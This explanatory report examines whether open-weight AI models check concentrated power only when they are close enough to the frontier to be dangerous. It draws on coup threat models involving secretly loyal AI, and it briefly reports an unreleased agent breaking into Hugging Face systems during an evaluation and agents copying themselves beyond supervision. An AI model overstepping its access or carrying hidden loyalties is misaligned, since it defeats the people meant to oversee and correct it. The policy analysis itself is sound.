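# Do open-weight AI models check concentrated power only when they are most open to misuse?

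## What open-weight release is, and the two dangers it bears on

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Krywko explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that a language model takes in vast amounts of text during training while an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model can predict text and so write its own. The weights contain much of what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer has a working copy of the model.

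The developers of the best-known systems generally keep that file to themselves. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, which customers can reach only through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe seven levels of access in the *International AI Safety Report*. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, the public can reach it through a single application, then through a programming interface, then through a service that lets customers train it further on the developer's machines. Models at all these levels still count as closed. A model becomes open-weight at the next level, where the developer puts the weights up for download. Later levels add the training data and code.

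### What a downloader can do

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was in effect a closed model for ten days. Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July 2026 and sold subscriptions. Within three days, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscribers. On 27 July it posted the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so users no longer needed Moonshot to use the model.

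The most immediate gain is privacy, because people who run the weights on their own hardware don't have to send their questions to the developer's machines, as customers of a closed model do. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. A user who has open weights and the code to run them can also see the full set of probabilities that the model calculates for any input.

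A downloader can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and it takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages and to medical note-taking. Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters that inspect what goes in and what comes out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a downloader can switch off the filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Users also find prompts that trick closed models into answering harmful requests, but the developers of those models can watch for such attempts and close the account.

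Few individuals will run K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, put the minimum cost of doing so at about 2 million yuan, roughly 300,000 US dollars. Most people who want a model of this size will probably rent it from a company that hosts the weights, and 张 counted six platforms outside China that had K3 ready on the day of release. A host can monitor its customers and turn them away, much as a closed developer can, but it can't stop them from going to another host.

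Finally, people who download a model keep their copy. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 at the end of the month, after the government relaxed the controls. A similar order could make it illegal to use an open-weight model, but it could not disable copies people had already downloaded.

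### Why nobody can undo a release

Permanence is less attractive when a model is faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

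Hosting sites can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person who has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on NVIDIA's website signed by technology companies that defend open release, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. A developer therefore has to judge before release what people will manage to do with a model, including after they have altered it.

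### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the public gets. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires developers to publish the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, fall short because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms.

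Apertus 1.5, from two Swiss universities and a Swiss supercomputing centre, comes with its data, code and training recipes. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability. That may be changing. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of models whose developers present them as open source. It compares a 375-billion-parameter model with four strong open-weight rivals and finds it ahead of them on two benchmarks and second on eight more.

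The dangers discussed below depend mainly on the weights, which are enough to run a model, remove its safeguards and keep it, but not to build the next one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an early analysis of open models that companies that train models from scratch may retain much of the key knowledge even after releasing the weights, and that few companies can afford such training. A public that relies on open weights as a defence against powerful developers therefore still needs some developer to choose to keep releasing them.

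### The frontier and the lag

How much good or harm a release can do depends on how the model compares with others. The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given time. The public frontier excludes models that their developers have not released. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model first solves a class of problems in January and an open-weight model does so in July, the lag for that capability is six months. Counting only released models may underestimate the lag, because a developer can reach the same level in private well before anyone outside knows.

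K3 came close to the public frontier. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell behind Fable 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also reports that K3 was second only to Fable 5 on an evaluation of office work by AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

### Power concentration

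Power concentration means that a few people, firms or governments gain AI-based power that others cannot resist or hold to account. A check is anything that makes it harder for a leading developer or state to exploit its advantage. People who argue about open weights often have different kinds of power in mind, and three of these kinds need separate treatment.

One is the market power of developers. If only a few firms sell capable models, they set prices and terms, and a business that has built its work around one supplier cannot easily switch. This is the main worry in the letter on NVIDIA's website, whose signers warn of gains "concentrated in a few hands" and of customers locked into a single provider.

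Another kind is a government's power over its own people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in the company's July 2026 statement *Our position on open-weights models* that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance and far deeper repression than they can manage now. He discusses this together with the possibility that such a government achieves "permanent military superiority". That superiority would be an example of the remaining kind, a decisive lead, which lets one state or group overpower all others. A company or a faction could in principle gain such a lead too.

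A tool that restrains one of these may do nothing about another. A cheap and fairly good open-weight model might be enough to hold down a developer's prices. It is much less clear whether the same model helps people whose government watches them with a better one, especially since the government can download the open model too.

### Mass misuse and uncontrolled deployment

Mass misuse means that many people become able to use a model for serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For example, someone with no training in virology might download a capable model, fine-tune away its refusals and follow its guidance towards making a dangerous virus. Amodei, in Anthropic's statement, worries that sufficiently capable models would let attackers do this quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Altered open-weight models already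 cause harm on a smaller scale. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Uncontrolled deployment means a capable model is running where nobody responsible can monitor, correct or stop it. This can happen without ill intent, for example if somebody sets an agent to work on rented servers and loses track of it while it keeps acting or copies itself to other machines.

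Closed models can escape supervision too, at least for a while. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews.com, adds that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its defence. Because OpenAI had kept the weights, it was in a position to shut the agent down. An agent built on public weights could do the same thing on machines that no developer can reach.

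### One release, two readings

K3's debut triggered the open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed, with OpenAI among the later ones, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei's statement appeared on the day Moonshot posted K3's weights.

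Someone who most fears mass death from misuse and someone who most fears permanent rule by a few can agree on every fact about K3 and still judge its release differently. K3 is close to the public frontier, so it can do nearly as much as the best models on sale. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. For the first person, each of these facts makes the release worse. For the second, K3 gives outsiders something comparable to what the leaders have, no developer decides what users may ask of it because they can alter it, and no government can take it away. The two could also read the Fable 5 order in opposite ways. The first could see a government able to act at once on a suspected weakness, while the second could see a government able to switch off, with one letter, a tool that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

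People's views on release depend on what they think it does, as well as on which danger they fear most. The signers of the letter on NVIDIA's website argue that open weights help against misuse because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. Amodei also fears dominant states but does not see release as a remedy. On this view, it does not matter whether an authoritarian government's models have open weights, and the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. Amodei does accept that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses, and denies ever having sought a ban. Both sides' views match their commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

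CSET noted that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening later, riskier ones. But a model weak enough to release safely may also be too weak to check anyone's power, and that suspicion is behind the argument this report examines.

The question is whether open-weight models check concentrated power only when they are close enough to the frontier to be most dangerous, or also when they trail it. If trailing models are a real check too, how far behind can they fall before they stop being one, and can society have that check without the danger of misuse?

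This report first states the argument exactly, then describes how analysts and companies have weighed the two dangers. Next, it compares the argument's premises with measurements of the lag, tests of how much open-weight models add to the harm that other tools already allow, market data on prices and use, and cases involving governments. Proposals for keeping the check while reducing the danger come after this evidence because they depend on it.

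## The argument step by step, with a simple model

### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) contains both halves of the argument. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas, which is broader than releasing weights. He reasons that if every developer can use the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier. A single developer is then less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Reducing that risk was among the stated motives for founding OpenAI. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of the founders, as saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

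Bostrom also describes how that could go wrong. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against it stays prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors have the technology, one of them will probably release the organism eventually, perhaps by accident or in a war, and the probability rises with the number of actors.

A close race would also make it harder for a careful developer to slow down. Bostrom imagines an AI that is fully functional but needs six more months of work before its makers can control it. A team with a long lead can do that work, but if rivals are just behind, it may have to skip the work or lose the lead to someone less careful.

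Bostrom comes closest to this argument when he discusses timing. Openness may do little harm early on, because whatever developers publish then would have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. A project might therefore start open and close later. But a project that keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI, and the hope of preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons for being open. On this reasoning, openness guards against monopoly only if it lasts into the period when it can do the most harm.

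In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied similar concerns to models that the public can download. They call these models open source, but they mean any model whose architecture and weights are public, so their reasoning also applies to open-weight models. They conclude that open release has brought substantial net benefits so far, but that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models in the near future may outweigh the benefits, at least at first.

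They also doubt that release spreads power very far. They distinguish between influence over who develops AI, who uses it, who profits from it and who decides how to govern it. Release does most for development and least for governance. Even in development, outsiders mostly adapt models built by one of the few frontier developers. Release may strengthen that developer, because it can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its models.

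### The premises

Put together, these ideas give the following argument.

1. An open-weight model checks a leading developer or state only if it is close to the frontier.
2. How much harm people can do with an open-weight model depends on what the model can do.
3. Both the check and the possible harm increase as the open-weight model gets closer to the frontier.
4. The check and the danger therefore peak together.

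The first premise rests on the idea that a leader's advantage comes from having something others lack. For example, the research organisation Forethought treats exclusive access to advanced AI as a source of power in its own right. If outsiders have a model nearly as good as the leader's, customers can refuse a high price, and the target of a cyberattack can look for the same weaknesses as the attacker. As the gap widens, customers with demanding work go back to the leader, and the defender starts to miss weaknesses that the attacker finds.

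How wide a gap is too wide depends on which models provide most of AI's value. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* (2024), Seger described two ways the market could settle. If nearly all the value comes from the most capable and expensive models, open models do nothing to weaken the leaders. If cheaper models are good enough for most purposes, open ones could matter a great deal. Seger thought it impossible to say which would happen.

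The four lines above also do not by themselves support the stronger claim that open-weight models check power *only* when they are dangerous. Even if the check and the danger peak together, a model some way behind the frontier might provide a modest check and hardly any danger.

### Relative and absolute capability

The argument changes its measure of capability halfway through. How well an open-weight model checks concentrated power depends on its capability relative to the best existing model, while the risk of misuse depends on its absolute capability compared with what society can defend against.

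Seger and colleagues distinguish how capable a model is from how close it is to the frontier. They write about "highly capable" models rather than "frontier" models because the frontier moves. They think a model that can cause serious harm calls for caution even if it is well behind the frontier. In the Hear This Idea interview, Seger imagined a level of capability above which open release would be really dangerous. Closed models would cross it first, and the danger would arrive later, when open models reached it.

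For example, suppose an open-weight model can find a certain class of flaws in web browsers. If a leading developer has a model that finds much subtler flaws, the open model offers little protection against that developer. But criminals can still use the open model to find and exploit browser flaws if browser makers haven't fixed the ones it can find. That danger depends on the fixes, regardless of how the model ranks against others.

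So the third premise holds only if society's defences follow the frontier with a delay, a further assumption that people who make the argument often leave unstated. If defences kept up with the frontier exactly, moving closer to it would make an open-weight model a better check without making it more dangerous. Any delay is enough for the check and the danger to peak together. The stronger claim, that there is no check without danger, requires a delay longer than the furthest an open-weight model can lag behind the frontier and still be a useful check.

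Several things determine the length of that delay. Researchers discuss the offence-defence balance, which Bengio and colleagues define as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given domain. Seger and colleagues borrow a list of factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more. The factors are whether each side would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

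Ordinary software does well on this list. Programmers can usually patch a flaw quickly and completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Seger and colleagues tentatively expect publication to favour attackers more as AI models become more capable. Seger explained why in a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. Flaws in advanced models are still easy to find, but large research teams struggle to fix them. People who run their own copy may also not want the fix, since safety fixes often stop a model from doing something.

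Those remarks concern flaws in AI models, but the same questions apply to anything an attacker might use a model against. For a flaw in a browser, the defence delay is the time programmers need to find it, write a patch and get people to install it. For a new virus, the delay might include developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and vaccinating people, which is why Amodei expected a biological defence to take years even in the best case.

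### A model with four quantities

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see when the argument holds. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are examples, not measurements. It puts all capability on a single scale, measured in points, and uses four quantities:

- *g* is the number of points by which the frontier rises each month.
- *L* is the lag of the best open-weight model, in months.
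- *B* is the defence delay, in months. Defences cover everything the frontier could do *B* months ago.
- *K* is the largest gap, in points, at which the open-weight model still works as a check.

In month *t* the frontier is at *gt*, the open-weight model at *g*(*t* − *L*) and the defences at *g*(*t* − *B*). The open-weight model is ahead of the defences when *g*(*t* − *L*) is greater than *g*(*t* − *B*), which simplifies to *L* < *B*. The model is therefore dangerous if it reaches the public before the defences do. The pace of progress, *g*, does not affect this condition, but it does affect the size of the model's lead over the defences, which is *g*(*B* − *L*) points.

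The gap between the open-weight model and the frontier is *gL* points. The check therefore works when *gL* ≤ *K*, or *L* ≤ *K*/*g*, so *K*/*g* is the longest useful lag. Unlike the condition for danger, this limit depends on the pace of progress, because a faster frontier opens the same gap in fewer months.

A lag that is both safe and useful has to be at least *B* and at most *K*/*g*. Such a lag exists only if

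*B* ≤ *K*/*g*.

The argument depends on how quickly society can protect itself against a new capability. Open-weight models can check concentrated power without the danger of misuse if, and only if, that protection is in place before a model with the capability falls too far behind the best models to matter.

Suppose the frontier rises 2 points a month, and open-weight models can check concentrated power only if they are no more than 12 points behind it. They can then lag by at most 12/2 = 6 months and still act as a check. Suppose also that defences take 3 months to catch up with a new cyber capability and 24 months to catch up with a new biological one.

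| Lag behind the frontier | Does the check work? | Does the model outrun cyber defences? | Does the model outrun biological defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 6 months | Yes | No | Yes |
| Over 6 but under 24 months | No | No | Yes |
| 24 months or more | No | No | No |

For cyberattacks, an open-weight model that trails the frontier by 3 to 6 months is safe and still useful as a check on concentrated power. For biology, no lag makes a model both safe and useful. A model that trails by 6 months or less can check power but is also dangerous, as the argument predicts. A lag of between 6 and 24 months is worse than the argument predicts, because the model is too old to check anyone's power but defences against its misuse are not yet ready.

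A general-purpose model usually has both kinds of ability, so someone who downloads it for its coding skills also gets any virology knowledge it contains. A lag of 4 months would therefore not be safe just because browser makers had their defences ready. The lag would have to be at least as long as the longest defence delay, unless the developer can leave the dangerous knowledge out.

Faster progress makes the position worse. If the frontier rises 4 points a month, the longest useful lag falls to 3 months, which equals the cyber delay. Only a lag of exactly 3 months is then both safe and useful, compared with a three-month range before, and any further acceleration would rule that out too. In biology, a model 6 months behind would exceed the defences by 72 points, up from 36. This assumes that defenders work no faster than before. If they used the better AI to halve the cyber delay to 1.5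 months, the safe range would run from 1.5 to 3 months. That might be realistic for writing patches, but it is harder to see AI halving the time needed for clinical trials or for replacing old hospital equipment.

The result also depends on what kind of power the model is meant to check. A firm that wants to summarise contracts cheaply might accept a model 60 points behind the frontier. If the frontier rises 2 points a month, the longest useful lag would be 30 months, and a lag of 24 to 30 months would be safe even in biology. A country that fears a rival's military lead might need a model within 4 points, or 2 months, of the frontier, so even the 3-month cyber delay would be too long. With the same models and defences, the argument can therefore fail when the aim is to check a developer's prices but hold when the aim is to check a decisive lead.

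### One released model as it ages

So far *L* has described the best open-weight model at a given moment. It can also describe the age of one model's capabilities, in which case each row of the table shows that model at a different stage.

If a developer releases a model 2 months behind the frontier, and the frontier again rises 2 points a month, the model at first works as a check, but neither cyber nor biological defences can yet handle it. Cyber defences catch up after one month. After four months the model is 6 months behind the frontier, which is too far to work as a check from then on. Biological defences catch up only after 22 months. For the 18 months in between, the model is no longer a check but is still dangerous because of biological misuse, and its developer can't withdraw it.

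An earlier or slightly later release would not change the 18 months, because the check ends when the model's capabilities are *K*/*g* = 6 months old and the biological danger ends when they are *B* = 24 months old, whatever the release date. A developer who held the model back until its capabilities were 24 months old would avoid the danger, but would also miss the whole period when the model was a check. In cyber, defences catch up before the check ends, which leaves three months when the model is both safe and useful.

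The check wears off, so maintaining it requires a supply of new models. If someone released a model every six months, each two months behind the frontier at release, the public's best model would be eight months behind just before the next one arrived. The check would lapse for the last two months of every six, but the biological danger would continue throughout, because each new model would arrive long before defences had caught up with the last.

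### What one more release adds

Other models usually exist already, so the effect of a release depends on what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method on this comparison. They define marginal risk as the additional risk society faces because of open models, relative to closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other reference point. For instance, an open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk.

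Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then asks how much of the harm occurs already and what defences are in place. The analyst does this before looking for evidence that open models make things worse. The last two steps are to judge how easily defences could adapt and to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They think the debate had been so heated partly because researchers had been answering different parts of the question.

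They also worked through two examples. One was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low at the time because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models as well. That judgement is now nearly three years old. It also rested on their stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, which in the model above means a short defence delay.

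Their other example was sexual images of real people made without consent, where they found a considerable marginal risk. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of the models could run on a phone or a laptop, and plausible defences seemed hard to build. If nobody finds a defence, *B* has no upper limit, and a model that can make such images stays dangerous however old it gets. These open models do harm, but an image generator that runs on a phone is unlikely to do much to check the power of a leading developer or a government.

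The same comparison works for the check, although Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks. A release strengthens the check only if it leaves outsiders closer to the frontier than existing open-weight models already did. If the best open-weight model is 8 months behind, then with the original numbers, releasing another model at 8 months changes neither the check nor the danger. Releasing a model at 4 months cuts the gap from 16 points to 8, which is below the limit of 12 and restores the check. It adds nothing to the cyber danger, because defences already cover what the model can do. But the biological margin, the amount by which the public's best model outruns the defences, rises from 32 points to 40. Someone deciding about this release would have to weigh restoring the check against increasing an already large biological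 danger by a quarter.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) draws similar conclusions about risk. It treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, and asks for the most intensive testing when a release is more capable than the best closed models. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm will follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. If people can still trick such a model into answering harmful requests, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical.

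Two equally capable models are not always interchangeable, though. One may be cheaper to run or easier to strip of its refusals, which would make it more dangerous than its score suggests. The check on concentrated power also depends on a supply of new open models, and a second developer who releases weights makes that supply more reliable, because if one developer keeps its next model closed, the other may still release its own.

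### The moving baseline

Comparing each release only with the last can miss how much capability has accumulated. Suppose each new open-weight model goes 2 points beyond the one before while defences stand still. After ten releases, the public has 20 more points of undefended capability, though no single comparison showed more than 2. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it, and Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about successive open-weight releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, calling it a slippery slope.

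It is also unclear whose models belong in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies may count models they expect rivals to release, each can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. It recommends stating any increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

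One way to avoid these problems is to measure danger relative to the defences rather than the previous release. The margin *g*(*B* − *L*) stays the same when a rival publishes something similar, and it grows if many small releases bring the open models closer to the frontier. A developer could still argue, perhaps correctly, that its own release added nothing to the margin, but a government that tracked the margin would see it grow as releases accumulated.

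Small contributions to the check on concentrated power also add up. If ten developers have each released a model 4 months behind the frontier, any one of them could have stayed closed without weakening the check, but if all ten had, there would be no check. An analyst who counts the total danger of many releases but only the marginal benefit of each will almost always conclude against release, and one who does the reverse will conclude in favour.

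### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is computing power. Bostrom observed that once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence follows existing wealth and power more closely. Two states with the same open-weight model are not equals if one can run a thousand times as many copies. A shortage of computing power probably limits the check on concentrated power more than it limits the danger of misuse. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most a few cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Today's leading open-weight models need much more hardware. But Seger and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need to run a model at a large scale, since finding a single critical weakness in a power grid could be enough. Someone trying to match a leading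 developer or a rival army does need that scale.

Another simplification is that, in the model, the check stops at exactly *K* points while the danger grows steadily with capability. In reality the check probably fades gradually, as one group of customers after another finds the open model inadequate, and the danger may increase in jumps. A model that can guide a novice through nine of the ten steps towards making a virus may be nearly useless to someone who can't manage the tenth, and a small improvement could then matter more than all the earlier ones. An open-weight model that is still below such a threshold may be safe even though defences have not caught up with the frontier.

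A single scale also implies that a model trails by the same distance in everything. But an open-weight model could be 2 months behind in coding and 15 months behind in biology. Coding might then provide most of the check on concentrated power, while biology might account for most of the danger of misuse. We would need to measure the lags in each field to know whether they differ in this way.

Release can also change the defence delay, *B*. Filan mentions KataGo, an open program that plays the board game Go. Researchers found simple ways to beat it by confusing it, its developers tried to patch the weaknesses, and the researchers then tested the patches and published the results. Openness helped the defenders in that case, though they had a well-defined program to repair and researchers who were willing to help. Seger replies that this is a real benefit of openness, but one that is harder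 to get as systems become larger and more complex. The safe range is wider than the model suggests if open-weight release generally shortens *B*, and narrower if attackers learn faster than defenders.

Uncontrolled deployment fits the model only in part. Defences against an unsupervised AI agent might also lag behind the frontier, but such an agent could fail in ways that no human attacker would choose. Bostrom doubts that many AIs of similar strength would hold one another in check. If they are copies or slight modifications of one design, they may share a flaw. Open release could make shared flaws more likely, because it encourages people to build on the same code.

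The model also leaves out the leader's own behaviour. In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six months to make a system controllable. With the original numbers, any open-weight model close enough to be a check is at most six months behind, so a leader who paused for that long could lose its entire lead. The threat comes mainly from developers who can train the next model themselves, not from people who only download the weights. A leader with such developers close behind has less room to be careful, for the same reason that it has less room to exploit its position.

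Finally, the model measures only the danger of what the public holds, not the danger of the frontier itself. A closed frontier model is always ahead of the defences by *gB* points, or 48 points in the biological example. Filan asked Seger whether a model that is too dangerous for everyone to have is also too dangerous for anyone to have. Seger accepted that some people would draw that conclusion and stop development. But Seger thought that a coordinated pause was unlikely, that more capable systems could also bring great benefits, and that it is much easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous systems do not spread widely. That leaves the public relying on the few who hold those systems, the same people whose power a check would limit.

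## How analysts and companies have weighed the two dangers

Most writing on this trade-off is reasoned judgement. Writers describe how a danger could come about, sometimes estimate its probability, and decide which danger worries them more. Their conclusions differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about the lag, the defence delay and the pace of progress.

### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

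Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how those with a lead in AI could seize control of a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and they sometimes refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

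One route to a coup is through AI that is loyal to the person seizing power. A head of state could insist that military robots put his or her orders above the law, or the chief executive of an AI company could supply the army with models trained to be secretly loyal to the chief executive. Another route is exclusive access to AI much more capable than everyone else's. The few people who had it could set millions of copies to work finding weaknesses in military systems, then disable some of those systems and take control of others. They could also build weapons in secret, without human workers who might raise the alarm.

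Such a group wouldn't have to defeat a whole army, because a small force can win if the other units stay out of the fight. Forethought notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations will be able to afford to train frontier models, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one for security. Fewer people within each organisation may also use its best models, because AI will take over researchers' work and companies will restrict dangerous capabilities. Chief executives and heads of state could demand exemptions for themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public.

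Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. This applies the argument's first premise to a decisive lead. But Forethought would keep military capabilities from the public and have developers share other capabilities with outsiders such as auditors and legislators. It also warns that sharing a model may do little good if a few people control most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it.

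In episode 46 of Filan's podcast (2025), Filan asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the coup. Davidson answered that under exclusive access they have nothing comparable to use. If the army's robots are already loyal to one person, even a comparable model doesn't help opponents much, because they can't install it on hardware that the government controls.

Davidson thinks military AI loyal to a would-be ruler could be enough for a coup on its own, but finds it much less clear that exclusive access to advanced AI could be. Open weights would do most to counter exclusive access, the route Davidson is less sure about. They could also help indirectly against loyal military AI, since Davidson expects a would-be ruler to use exclusive access mainly to get loyal systems adopted.

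A limited form of exclusive access already exists. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) applies the argument to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The post points out that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it could cause targeted disruption at the right moment. Nothing suggests that anyone has tried this with Mythos, and spreading access over several large firms makes it harder for one of them to act alone. But the public had no comparable model to use as a check on any of them.

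### When a few months become an enormous gap

Forethought is more concerned about exclusive access once AI can do AI research by itself. The first project to reach that point would improve its models faster, and the better models would speed up the research again. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. A project with a four-month lead could then be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was ahead of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page.

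Three years of progress in four months is nine times the normal pace, so the frontier in the earlier example would rise 18 points a month instead of 2. If an open-weight model must be within 12 points of the frontier to be a useful check on concentrated power, the longest useful lag would fall from six months to about 20 days. At the end of the four months, a model four months behind would trail by 72 points instead of 8.

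*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, published later in 2025, gives Davidson's fuller calculation. It assumes that better software could eventually deliver the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent progress before reaching its limits, then runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The simulations give about a 40 per cent chance of at least three years of progress within four months, and about a 10 per cent chance of at least ten years. Over a full year, the chances are 60 and 20 per cent. So even on these estimates, the extreme case in which a four-month lead becomes a three-year one is somewhat less likely than not.

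Forethought lists several reasons why followers might keep up with the leading AI developer. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so groups with less money can often match a frontier model one or two years later. Someone might steal the leader's weights. Four groups trained very expensive models in the two decades to 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Forethought considers these reasons weaker than the pressures towards concentration.

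Alternatively, a rival four months behind could automate its own research four months later, then catch up if the leader's progress slows near the limits of what software can do. The gap would be temporary, but a few months might be long enough for a coup.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups are a more important risk than AI-enabled bioterrorism, but admitted not having compared them in depth. Davidson argued that many people want more power, and those who run AI companies and governments will have the means to take it, whereas few people want to kill everyone and almost everybody with power wants to stop them. A ruler with loyal AI might also stay in power indefinitely, while a biological attack is unlikely to cause extinction. Davidson said that preventing open release might become necessary eventually, or never, depending on how far open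 models lag behind closed ones and how long defences take to arrive.

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes. Most years would pass without a catastrophe, but each would carry a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions. The comparison is with a world where no such model has open weights and closed models have strong safeguards.

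The estimate starts from COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks open models of this kind would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. But an added chance of 0.1 per cent would mean only 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, either the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people with the added chance still at 0.1 per cent.

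Greenblatt expects some outcomes to be far worse than others, and suggests that one well-publicised attack could inspire more, as happens with mass shootings. The two figures are therefore compatible, but the total is precise to an order of magnitude at best.

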